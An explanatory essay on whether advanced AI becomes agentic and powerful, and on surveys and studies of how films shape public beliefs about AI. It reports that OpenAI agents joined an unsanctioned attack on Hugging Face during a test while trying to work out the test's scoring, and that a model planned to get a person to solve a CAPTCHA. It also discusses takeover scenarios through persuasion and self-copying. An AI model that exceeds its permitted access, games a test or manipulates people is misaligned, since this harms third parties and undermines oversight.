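Even Deep Thought removes an obstacle to its task by talking, though Adams meant the scene as a joke about pundits. When the machine announces its task, two philosophers burst in and threaten a national strike unless it stops looking for the answer. It tells them that it is already committed to the calculation, but that they could make fortunes by arguing in public about what the answer will be. They leave delighted.

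Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to make anything happen. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would rather be driven to their destination than get directions, just as an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a share price.

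The need for speed adds to this pressure. By Amdahl's law, a trading firm whose human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision can at most double its speed by improving the machine. Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with help from programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

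Gwern also argues that agents are better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and when to stop will often learn more from the same effort than one that works with whatever it is given. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This conclusion holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. The argument also leaves out the harm to the owner from mistakes. A bank may accept slower decisions so that a human signs off on every large transfer, and the law may require a hospital to have a human approve decisions.

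*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same claim about the market as Gwern. It also claims that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them "more driven", whether or not anyone wants this. The claim about the market is much easier to check than the claim about training, and it has turned out to be correct. The leading AI companies now sell agents that write software, search the web and operate other programs for hours, and companies buy them because they can do this.

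### Access, adoption and experiments

An agent with excellent plans still needs the means to carry them out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but they object to treating it as a separate species. They argue that its effects depend on its power rather than its intelligence. People today are not obviously born cleverer than people 5,000 years ago, but better tools have made them vastly more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare a future AI with people who use AI, rather than with unaided people.

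On this view, control is mostly ordinary engineering. Operators can monitor a system, audit it, install circuit breakers that cut it off and give it access only to what its job requires. The government in *Colossus* instead gives a new and untested system the most dangerous equipment in the country, then removes the means of stopping it.

Economic power also takes time to spread. A review in the online law journal Jotwell uses a legal example to explain the three stages that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays. Firms have to change how they work, insurers and regulators have to agree, and customers have to trust the result.

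Unreliability causes many of these delays. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an agent that has to consult a language model dozens of times to book a flight. Suppose each consultation independently has a 2% chance of going wrong. The chance that nothing goes wrong is then about 48% over 36 consultations and about 13% over 100. People who were impressed by such an agent in a demonstration would find it annoying as a product. AI systems also have much shorter time horizons at 80% success than at 50%, which is another sign that they are unreliable.

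Kapoor and Narayanan limit their own argument by acknowledging that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. For misuse, they rely instead on defenders being able to keep up, which is a separate and less certain claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, also argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to reach most factories, but a generator could not work out how to bypass its own fuse, as an AI system might with its safeguards.

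The writer Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence alone could solve most problems, even if everyone cooperated. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, first published in 2017), he uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. He argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, or go from past fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Researchers need to run new experiments, which yield contradictory data and lead to more experiments.

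Kelly is right when the answer isn't in the existing data, but sometimes it is. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while others described blood problems that those changes might relieve in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that affects the fingers. Hardly anyone had read both groups of papers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea. A machine that had read everything might find many such connections, but people would still have to run the trials.

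Kelly also says that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they have hidden thousands of acorns. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, agree that intelligence has many dimensions. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* answers "No", and grants that greater intelligence may not always lead directly to greater power. Bostrom's definition still works despite this objection, because a mind that meets it is smarter than humans along almost any dimension.

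### How a machine could gain access

People who expect intelligence to bring power usually point to the history of our own species. Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than deer, yet the survival of wild gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Pinker rejects this argument as part of a view of intelligence as an "all-powerful, wish-granting potion". Still, a fairly small difference between ape and human brains had enormous consequences, and humans gained power over gorillas without being given it.

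But it took a very long time. Anatomically modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time there were probably no more than a few million of them. They spread across most of the world with stone tools and probably helped drive many large animals to extinction, but farming, writing and industry came much later, to people with much the same brains. Intelligence made these developments possible, but they also required knowledge and equipment accumulated over generations. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the importance of tools. It is less reassuring about AI, which starts with humanity's accumulated knowledge and, increasingly, its tools.

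The gorilla analogy is also weak because people run the power stations that AI needs and can discuss in advance what to do about it, whereas gorillas could do neither with humans. *The Power of Intelligence*, another forum post, examines the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. One point in favour is that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were near the highest possible level of intelligence. That is a fair reason to expect a lot of room above human ability, but how much the extra ability would achieve depends on the task, as with noughts and crosses or the weather.

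Persuasion is one way to turn intelligence into access. Pinker says that without human cooperation, even a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", but human cooperation is often easy to get. People do things for money, out of kindness or because a message seems to come from their boss. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an OpenAI model that produced a plan to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Persuading a stranger to do a five-minute job is much easier than persuading a general to hand over missiles, and institutions that guard something valuable usually require several people to agree.

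The other is copying. It takes more than 20 years to raise and train a human engineer, whereas a trained AI model is a file, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. The copies can work day and night and have the same skills, though they may also have the same faults. Each one needs processors and electricity, so a program making more copies of itself would have to rent computers, steal time on them or persuade someone to provide them. Copying is most useful to a machine that already has some access, as the Daemon does after its first few companies.

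### Agents and effects in 2025 and 2026

According to METR's investigation of August 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a podcast soon afterwards, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026), which reported the remark, said the incident had alarmed people who already feared advanced AI. A critic writing for the University of Sydney called the incident a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, not a sign of emerging superintelligence, and wrote that the models had simply optimized to solve the test they had been given.

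The agents were not superintelligent, and there is no sign that they wanted to rule anyone, so the critic is probably right on both counts. METR judged that their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked. When something stood in the way of their task, they looked for a way around it. The case is important because they still behaved much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that far more powerful machines would.

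Nothing here suggests that intelligence produces a lust for power, so Pinker and LeCun's central claim still stands, but the reassurance they took from it is now much weaker. Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", and he described the systems of the time as unable to reason step by step. Neither remark is a good guide to today's agents. He also thought it absurd that people clever enough to build a superhuman AI would give it control without testing it first, but the damage in July happened during testing.

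Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence looks more plausible after the incident, since the agents did real harm while well short of superintelligence. So does Falk's interest in machines that escape control without outwitting everybody. But "without intelligence" is now an awkward description of systems that solve research-level problems in mathematics. Those results also count against the strongest reading of Mitchell, that high intellectual performance needs a body and emotions. She said only that it was "not at all clear" whether these things could be separated, and in mathematics it now seems that they can.

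Results from ASI-Bench support her warning about labels. Turing Post describes the benchmark as a set of 60 research projects from 11 sciences, which AI systems attempt with varying amounts of help. Scores fall sharply when the systems get the name of the method but not the written procedure. They change little more when the systems get only the goal and the data. This suggests that much of the systems' apparent research ability came from following instructions.

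Claims about long autonomous work need the same care. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. The newsletter still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some kinds of task without getting stuck. Gwern predicted that people would want such systems, and that demand has arrived faster than the systems have become dependable.

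AI has increased coding activity more than software output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People have to review and test the code and decide what is worth releasing, and users have limited time for new software. Part of the gap may also arise because AI tools write more code than a person would for the same feature. Counting lines of code would have greatly exaggerated the change in output.

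Radiology is the best-known case of a job that AI was supposed to end. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised that people should stop training radiologists, based on a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. One hospital is weak evidence, and the clinic might have hired even more radiologists without the software, but the case, like the coding study, is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The Hugging Face attack also fits their argument, but under the exception they made for attackers. Software companies and hospitals have to decide to adopt AI before it changes their work, whereas the attack affected Hugging Face without any such decision on its part.

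Kelly's record is mixed. He wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals, but METR's time horizons have since provided some, at least for software tasks. His argument about experiments has held up better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the other group. This fits the idea that laboratory work takes practice with real equipment as well as knowing what to do. The evidence is weak, though, because the percentages correspond to four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models are also now more than a year old.

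## What the public expects, and how far fiction accounts for it

Polls about how intelligent AI will become are hard to reconcile. In one survey of American adults in the autumn of 2025, about half expected superhuman AI within five years. In another, conducted within a month of the first, a clear majority thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence.

The five-year figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It gave them brief descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked when they expected each. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Few people have a forecast like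 this ready before a pollster asks, so the descriptions may have influenced the answers.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents rated how likely various statements about the future were, five of which are listed in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. Of those polled, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". Yet 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a person can, 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity.

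Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too advanced to control. Their answers may be consistent, since a machine can be impossible to stop without being intelligent, like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. But pollsters have long known that some people agree with almost any statement, and answering "somewhat likely" commits them to very little.

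Making people choose between the statements avoids this problem. YouGov's *Robot intelligence* is a twice-yearly survey that asks just over 1,000 American adults which statement they most agree with. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists the options as most robots having already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans, robots being able to do so in the future, robots never being able to do so, "None of these" and "Don't know". The survey began in January 2021, and Our World in Data describes it as one of the few sources that show how such opinions change over time. However, "robots" may make people think of walking machines rather than programs, and "higher levels of intelligence" covers everything from an android slightly more intelligent than a person to one of Banks's Minds.

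### When the public expects an eight-hour task

A forecast about a specific task is easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. It also asked for the longest 80% time horizon any system would reach by the end of 2026, and how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9.

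| Group | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success (median) | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 (median) | Expected impact by 2040 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours | 7.25 |
| AI experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours | 7.89 |

The public expected the slowest progress and the smallest effect. Its forecast for the end of 2026 was out of date before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, somewhat below Naam's estimate. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, which is METR's older and slower estimate, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The trend may not hold, but it would have to slow drastically for the public's date of 2037 to be right.

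These answers are evidence against the simple theory that films have led people to expect too much of AI too soon. They also conflict with the Future of Life Institute's survey. A superhuman AI could presumably finish an eight-hour programming job, so if half of Americans really expected such an AI by the autumn of 2030, at least half should also expect AI to do that job by then. But the public's median date for the job is about seven years later. The surveys had different samples and were seven months apart, which probably isn't enough to explain the gap. More likely, people answer a question about "superhuman AI" with a general impression and a question about eight hours of software work with an estimate, and never compare the two answers.

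### How intelligent AI seems today

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens to compare AI's ability to think with that of various people. Compared with the average person, 33% called AI better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. AI led the average toddler by 45 percentage points, the average high school student by 27 and the average college professor by one. Of the 14 individuals on the list, who included the respondents themselves, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out ahead of AI, by 27% to 23%. Donald Trump lost to AI by 52% to 19% and Joe Biden by 51% to 17%, though many respondents presumably used the question to insult politicians.

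The answers also depended on the kind of thinking. On factual questions, 44% rated AI ahead and 18% rated humans ahead. AI also led on complex reasoning, by 33% to 28%, but trailed on creativity, by 25% to 37%. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, which compared AI with professionals, found similarly uneven views. AI was rated better than professional translators by 42% and worse by 22%, while for scientific research the figures were 24% and 39%. Few of these people seem to picture a mind that is better at everything. Those who use AI a lot rated it higher than those who rarely or never do, so using the products may raise people's estimates as well as lower them.

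People can also overestimate machines that are not superintelligent. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier survey in which 88% of respondents believed that robots in the United States already performed surgery autonomously, although every surgical robot at the time needed a surgeon.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers people's hopes and fears about AI rather than its intelligence. The center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the second survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one. The two surveys covered 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected good effects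 (57%) than bad (16%). Expectations were worst for privacy, at 69% negative and 6% positive. For jobs, they were 58% negative and 12% positive.

Pessimism about AI is therefore poor evidence that someone is thinking of *The Terminator*. A person worried about losing a job or having a medical record leaked would also give a negative answer, and both could happen without AI becoming any more intelligent. In the same survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative effect, compared with 29% of heavy users. Users may have found AI less alarming than they expected, or alarmed people may have avoided it.

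### How a story could change a belief

Two theories guide most research on whether fiction affects such beliefs. *Cultivation* is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre moves people's beliefs towards the world it portrays. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s from studies of television. Television drama contains far more violence than most viewers' neighbourhoods do, and Gerbner argued that heavy viewers came to see the real world as more dangerous than light viewers did. In this theory, the effect comes from years of similar programmes, and any single one matters little. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres, including science fiction.

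*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, which psychologists think lowers resistance to what the story implies. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that people more absorbed in a story held beliefs more consistent with it afterwards. The romance in *Her* may affect viewers in this way.

Cultivation theory predicts that people who watch a lot of science fiction will expect different things from AI than people who watch little. Transportation theory predicts a difference between viewers who become absorbed in the story and viewers who don't, even when both watch equally often.

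Cultivation also depends on what the genre mostly shows, and it rarely shows a superintelligence. In the films that Saffari and colleagues counted, the typical artificial mind was humanlike, and most of the robot servants were loyal. Viewers seem to have noticed. When Nader and colleagues asked Americans which images they associated with AI in entertainment, helpful robots came first with 647 mentions, ahead of killer robots with 527. A lifetime of such films might lead people to expect a loyal, humanlike servant.

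### Does watching or believing the films matter?

Nader and colleagues tested both possibilities in the spring of 2020 with a survey of 1,222 people in the United States, chosen to match the census on age, education and gender. Respondents ticked the things they thought AI could do. Just over half ticked "replace human jobs", 19% "take over the world" and 7% "feel emotion".

People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news. If films were the main source of the takeover idea, it should have been more common among people who named them as a source. The result is inconclusive because most people had several sources and may not remember where they picked up an idea.

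Whether people thought the films were realistic seemed to matter more. Of the 455 people who thought entertainment represented AI realistically, 108 (24%) said AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who thought the portrayal was unrealistic. The odds ratio was 1.3.

This result is weaker than the paper suggests. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such surveys if the groups held the same views. But an ordinary chi-square test on the printed counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, or roughly one in five. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a doubling of the odds. A misprint or an unreported change in the test could explain the mismatch between the two p-values.

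The comparison also omits 592 respondents, presumably because they neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals were realistic. Subtracting the printed counts from the survey's totals gives an estimate of what these respondents believed.

| What AI can do | Portrayals realistic (455 people) | Portrayals unrealistic (175 people) | Everyone else (592 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 24% | 19% | 15% |
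| Run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 37% |
| Replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 43% |

People with no clear opinion of the films ticked fewer boxes of every kind. They may have cared less about AI or about the survey, so comparing them with people who found the films realistic would confuse interest in the subject with belief in the films. People who found the films unrealistic worried more about jobs and surveillance than those who found them realistic, perhaps because they took their idea of AI from the news. These differences are too large to put down to chance, but the difference over a takeover is not.

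The clearest link in the survey concerned romance rather than power. Among people with a definite view on both questions, 42% of those who found the portrayals realistic thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who found them unrealistic. But none of these links shows which belief came first, because a person who already thinks AI could take over the world has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

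### Following the same people for six months

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) dealt with part of this problem by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in September and October, so they could test whether people who watched more science fiction in March had changed their views more by the autumn.

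The first survey included an open question about what came to mind when people thought of artificial intelligence. Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet, 15 who named *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith, and 10 who named HAL or *2001*. Another 56 people, about 3% of the sample, mentioned the end of the world or a machine takeover. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a catastrophe or a tool of progress.

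Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in support for AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 4. It mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, those who often watched science fiction had a predicted score of 2.89 in the autumn, compared with 2.30 for those who didn't watch it. Among people who never followed such news, the scores were almost the same. Among frequent viewers, however, those who regularly talked about technology scored lower (1.77) than those who never did (2.65).

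Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage made the friendly machines in films seem more plausible, while people's conversations focused on the menacing ones because they are more fun to talk about. They had no record of the conversations, so this is a guess. Adding all three combinations to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%, and one of the three, between news and conversation, did not involve fiction. People's views in March were by far the best predictor of their views in the autumn.

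The study is stronger evidence of causation than a single survey, but it is not proof, because people who watch science fiction and follow technology news may have changed their minds for some other reason. It also measured support for AI rather than beliefs about what AI can do. Someone can oppose AI because they think it is weak and unreliable, or support it because they hope it will soon be more intelligent than any human.

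### Absorption and the uploaded mind

An online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 came closer to measuring a belief about future technology by asking how likely people were to develop a way to upload human minds to a computer, as happens to Will Caster in *Transcendence*. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely). They also said how often they watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching, and how closely they followed news about science and technology.

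People who felt more immersed in what they watched were slightly more likely to believe that mind uploading would come, but how often they watched did not directly predict this belief. After adjusting for the other factors, each step up the four-point immersion scale was associated with an increase of 0.09 in the likelihood rating. The most immersed viewers therefore rated mind uploading about a quarter of a point likelier than people who felt no immersion. For news about science and technology, each step was associated with an increase of 0.29, about three times as much.

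This pattern fits narrative transportation better than simple cultivation, but the survey could not cleanly separate the two. Anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month received an immersion score of zero, so the scale partly measured how often people watched. People who already find mind uploading plausible may also be more easily absorbed in a film about it. The news result is another reason for caution, because newspapers and television have covered mind uploading as a serious prospect, and a belief that sounds like science fiction need not come from fiction.

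### Skynet with a caption

In a randomized experiment, people's opinions can't determine what they watch. James Bingaman and colleagues ran one in *"Siri, show me scary images of artificial intelligence"* (2021), which Brewer and colleagues summarize. Participants saw either menacing machines from science fiction, such as Skynet and Ultron, or harmless helper robots. They also received a text that presented AI as either a tool of social progress or a Pandora's box.

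Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the menacing images with the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who saw the helper robots with the text about progress. The researchers thought each picture helped people interpret the text that matched it. If so, a picture of Skynet has most of its effect when it accompanies an argument that AI is dangerous.

This is fairly indirect evidence of film-makers' influence. The experiment used still images rather than stories, so it could not test absorption. Most participants had probably seen the films years earlier, and the pictures may have reminded them of an attitude they already held. Again, the experiment measured support, and a change in support does not show whether participants came to think of machines like Skynet as more intelligent.

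### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest to learn how people use films when they think aloud about AI, which surveys with fixed answers cannot show. They interviewed 30 students before ChatGPT's release, between October 2021 and April 2022, and 30 after it, between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was studying science or engineering or worked in computing, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter list earlier work on the same question, including a 2019 paper by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal.

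To separate what students could imagine from what they expected, the interviewers asked them to describe a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked in another part of the interview what would probably happen. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a title in place of a description, and one answered the question about a negative future with just "Like the Matrix!" One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight others said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

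Only two of the students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. The rest thought it contained some truth in exaggerated form, and they typically placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films unfairly negative. The interviewers noticed that some real concerns might lose credibility because they resemble a film.

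The students found good futures much harder to describe than bad ones. Their negative scenarios were mostly what researchers call strong AI narratives, stories about human-like or superhuman machines, and included uprisings and the collapse of civilization. Their positive ones contained smart homes, robot vacuum cleaners and less housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to the shortage of detailed utopias in popular culture. That is plausible, though a disaster may also be easier to describe because only one thing has to go wrong.

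Students in the later round relied less on science fiction. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some, however, thought the old films looked more realistic now that a program could speak fluently. The two rounds involved different students and were separated by three years of news coverage, so direct experience of AI may not be the only cause of the change. The change is still a reason to be cautious about the older American studies, because Nader, Brewer, Bingaman and their colleagues all collected their data before ChatGPT, when people had less experience of real machines that talk.

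Sixty students in one city cannot represent the public, and asking them to imagine a terrible future with robots is likely to prompt film titles. The interviews are most useful for showing that people can imagine an event without expecting it. A student who says "Like the Matrix!" is using the film as a convenient picture, and may still think the event has no chance of happening this century. Counting mentions of Skynet would therefore greatly overstate how many people believe in it.

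### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies measured how far respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence, or how quickly. They measured support, fear, or whether people thought something was possible or likely at all. YouGov's 2026 comparison of AI with toddlers and professors comes closest to measuring degree, but YouGov did not ask respondents what they watched. This research therefore leaves open whether fiction gives people exaggerated ideas of an intelligence explosion.

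A randomized experiment could test whether fiction affects what people expect of AI by changing the speed of a takeoff and leaving the rest of the story alone. Researchers would make two versions of a half-hour film with the same actors, machine and frightening ending. One group of participants would watch the machine go from human-level ability to superintelligence in a night. A second would watch it take ten years and many failed attempts. A third would watch an equally exciting film without AI, and a fourth would read the one-night account as an expert's prediction, to show whether fiction has any effect that a plain statement lacks.

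Two weeks later, the participants would answer what looked like an unrelated survey. The delay matters because people who have just watched a film can guess what the researchers want to hear. The main question would be how long it will take, once an AI is as good as a capable engineer, for AI to outperform the best people in nearly every field. Answers might range from minutes to centuries, or "never", so the researchers should compare medians rather than averages, which a few enormous answers would distort.

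Other questions would separate capability from agency and power. Researchers could ask participants how long a superintelligence would need to find a cure for a disease if it had to wait for laboratory experiments, whether it would want anything nobody had asked it to want, and what it could do if nobody gave it access to money or machines. A film might easily change one of these beliefs without changing the others.

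If viewers of the one-night version gave much shorter times than viewers of the ten-year version, the plot's timetable must have influenced them, because both groups saw the same menace. If the two groups gave similar answers but both differed from viewers of the film without AI, the story's subject or mood would be the more likely cause. To test absorption, the researchers could interrupt the film with advertisements for a random half of each audience. Asking people afterwards how absorbed they felt would be less convincing, for the same reason as in the mind-uploading survey.

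The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that one version raised the share of people who thought AI could take over the world from 19% to 24%, the difference in Nader and colleagues' table. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,050 people in each of the four groups, or 4,200 in total. The smaller group in that table had 175 people.

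Even then, the experiment would measure only the effect of one more film on people who have known about killer computers since childhood. Finding no effect would not rule out cultivation theory, which concerns years of exposure. In a longer version, researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of several thousand people a free film or series about superintelligent machines every month for a year, and offer the other half something else. They would then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never watched, because people who choose to watch all twelve probably differed from the others from the start.

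## When a story may be used in an argument about AI

People cite films in arguments about AI whether or not the films have changed what they expect from it. More than half the time Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that such replies are a mistake even when nobody believes the films. *Fictional evidence* is an invented event that someone treats as an observed one.

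### Why invented events are poor evidence

Yudkowsky's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authors choose events because they suit the story.
2. Events picked for that reason are not a representative sample of possible futures.
3. Vivid detail makes an event seem likelier than it is.
4. Anyone who forecasts from stories will therefore tend to expect the wrong events, and with too much confidence.

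Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Correcting for this bias toward entertaining outcomes would not be enough to make a story usable as a forecast, because a story follows a single line of events and a forecast has to assign probabilities to many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

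Yudkowsky's complaint is that people treat Skynet's attack as a case to learn from, as they might treat a war on another planet, even though they don't believe it happened. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the attack. Yudkowsky once made the same mistake. Someone argued that Vinge expected little from brain-computer interfaces, because a character who has one in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realized that he was defending the abilities of someone who had never existed.

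A film also influences which question people discuss. Picking one possibility out of 2^100 equally likely ones takes 100 yes-or-no answers. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped almost all the questions needed to single out that scenario and is arguing only about the last few.

### Five steps at 80%

In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail can make a claim seem more probable. In the best known, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice at university. 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics replied that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not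 a feminist.

Another of their experiments avoids this objection because nobody saw both statements. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. An invasion gives the suspension a cause, as a plot would, so the less likely combination seemed more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

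Suppose a story about AI has five steps. A company automates its own research, the resulting systems become superintelligent, they acquire aims that nobody intended, nobody notices in time, and they take control. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the story has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%. The story feels likely because each step does, but it will probably not happen. For the whole story to reach 80%, each step would need a probability of almost 96%. Adding a sixth detail with an 80% chance, such as the year the takeover happens, lowers the story's probability to 26%.

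The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, because a critic can split any event into enough steps to make it look improbable. The 33% is the probability of this particular story, and its ending could also come about in other ways. If three independent routes to a machine takeover each had a probability of 33%, the chance of a takeover by at least one of them would be about 70%.

### What a story can do

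An invented event can sometimes settle an argument. Galileo asked what would happen if someone tied a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy things fall faster, as Aristotle's followers held, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than either stone and so should fall faster than both. Readers can see that the theory contradicts itself without dropping any stones, because they can check every step of the argument. A film can show that an idea is coherent in the same way, but only if it includes the steps. Viewers may accept an idea without checking whether it is coherent, as they do in *Terminator 2*, where nobody invented the processor because its design was copied from a chip sent back from the future.

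Stories are also good for exposing hidden assumptions. In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury must obey orders and, as a lower priority, protect itself. An engineer casually tells it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, and it circles the pool at the distance where the weak order and the strong danger balance. A reader who thought that a short list of ranked rules would settle a robot's behaviour learns that it might not. One possible case is enough to refute the claim that such rules must work, but it doesn't show how often real machines would get stuck.

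Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, proposed calling this kind of help "fictional insight". Evidence should change how probable a person thinks a hypothesis is, whereas insight can supply a hypothesis the person had never considered. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need insight, because it would already have thought of every hypothesis. Dai credits several insights that strongly influenced his life to one piece of fiction from 1992, the year Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* was published.

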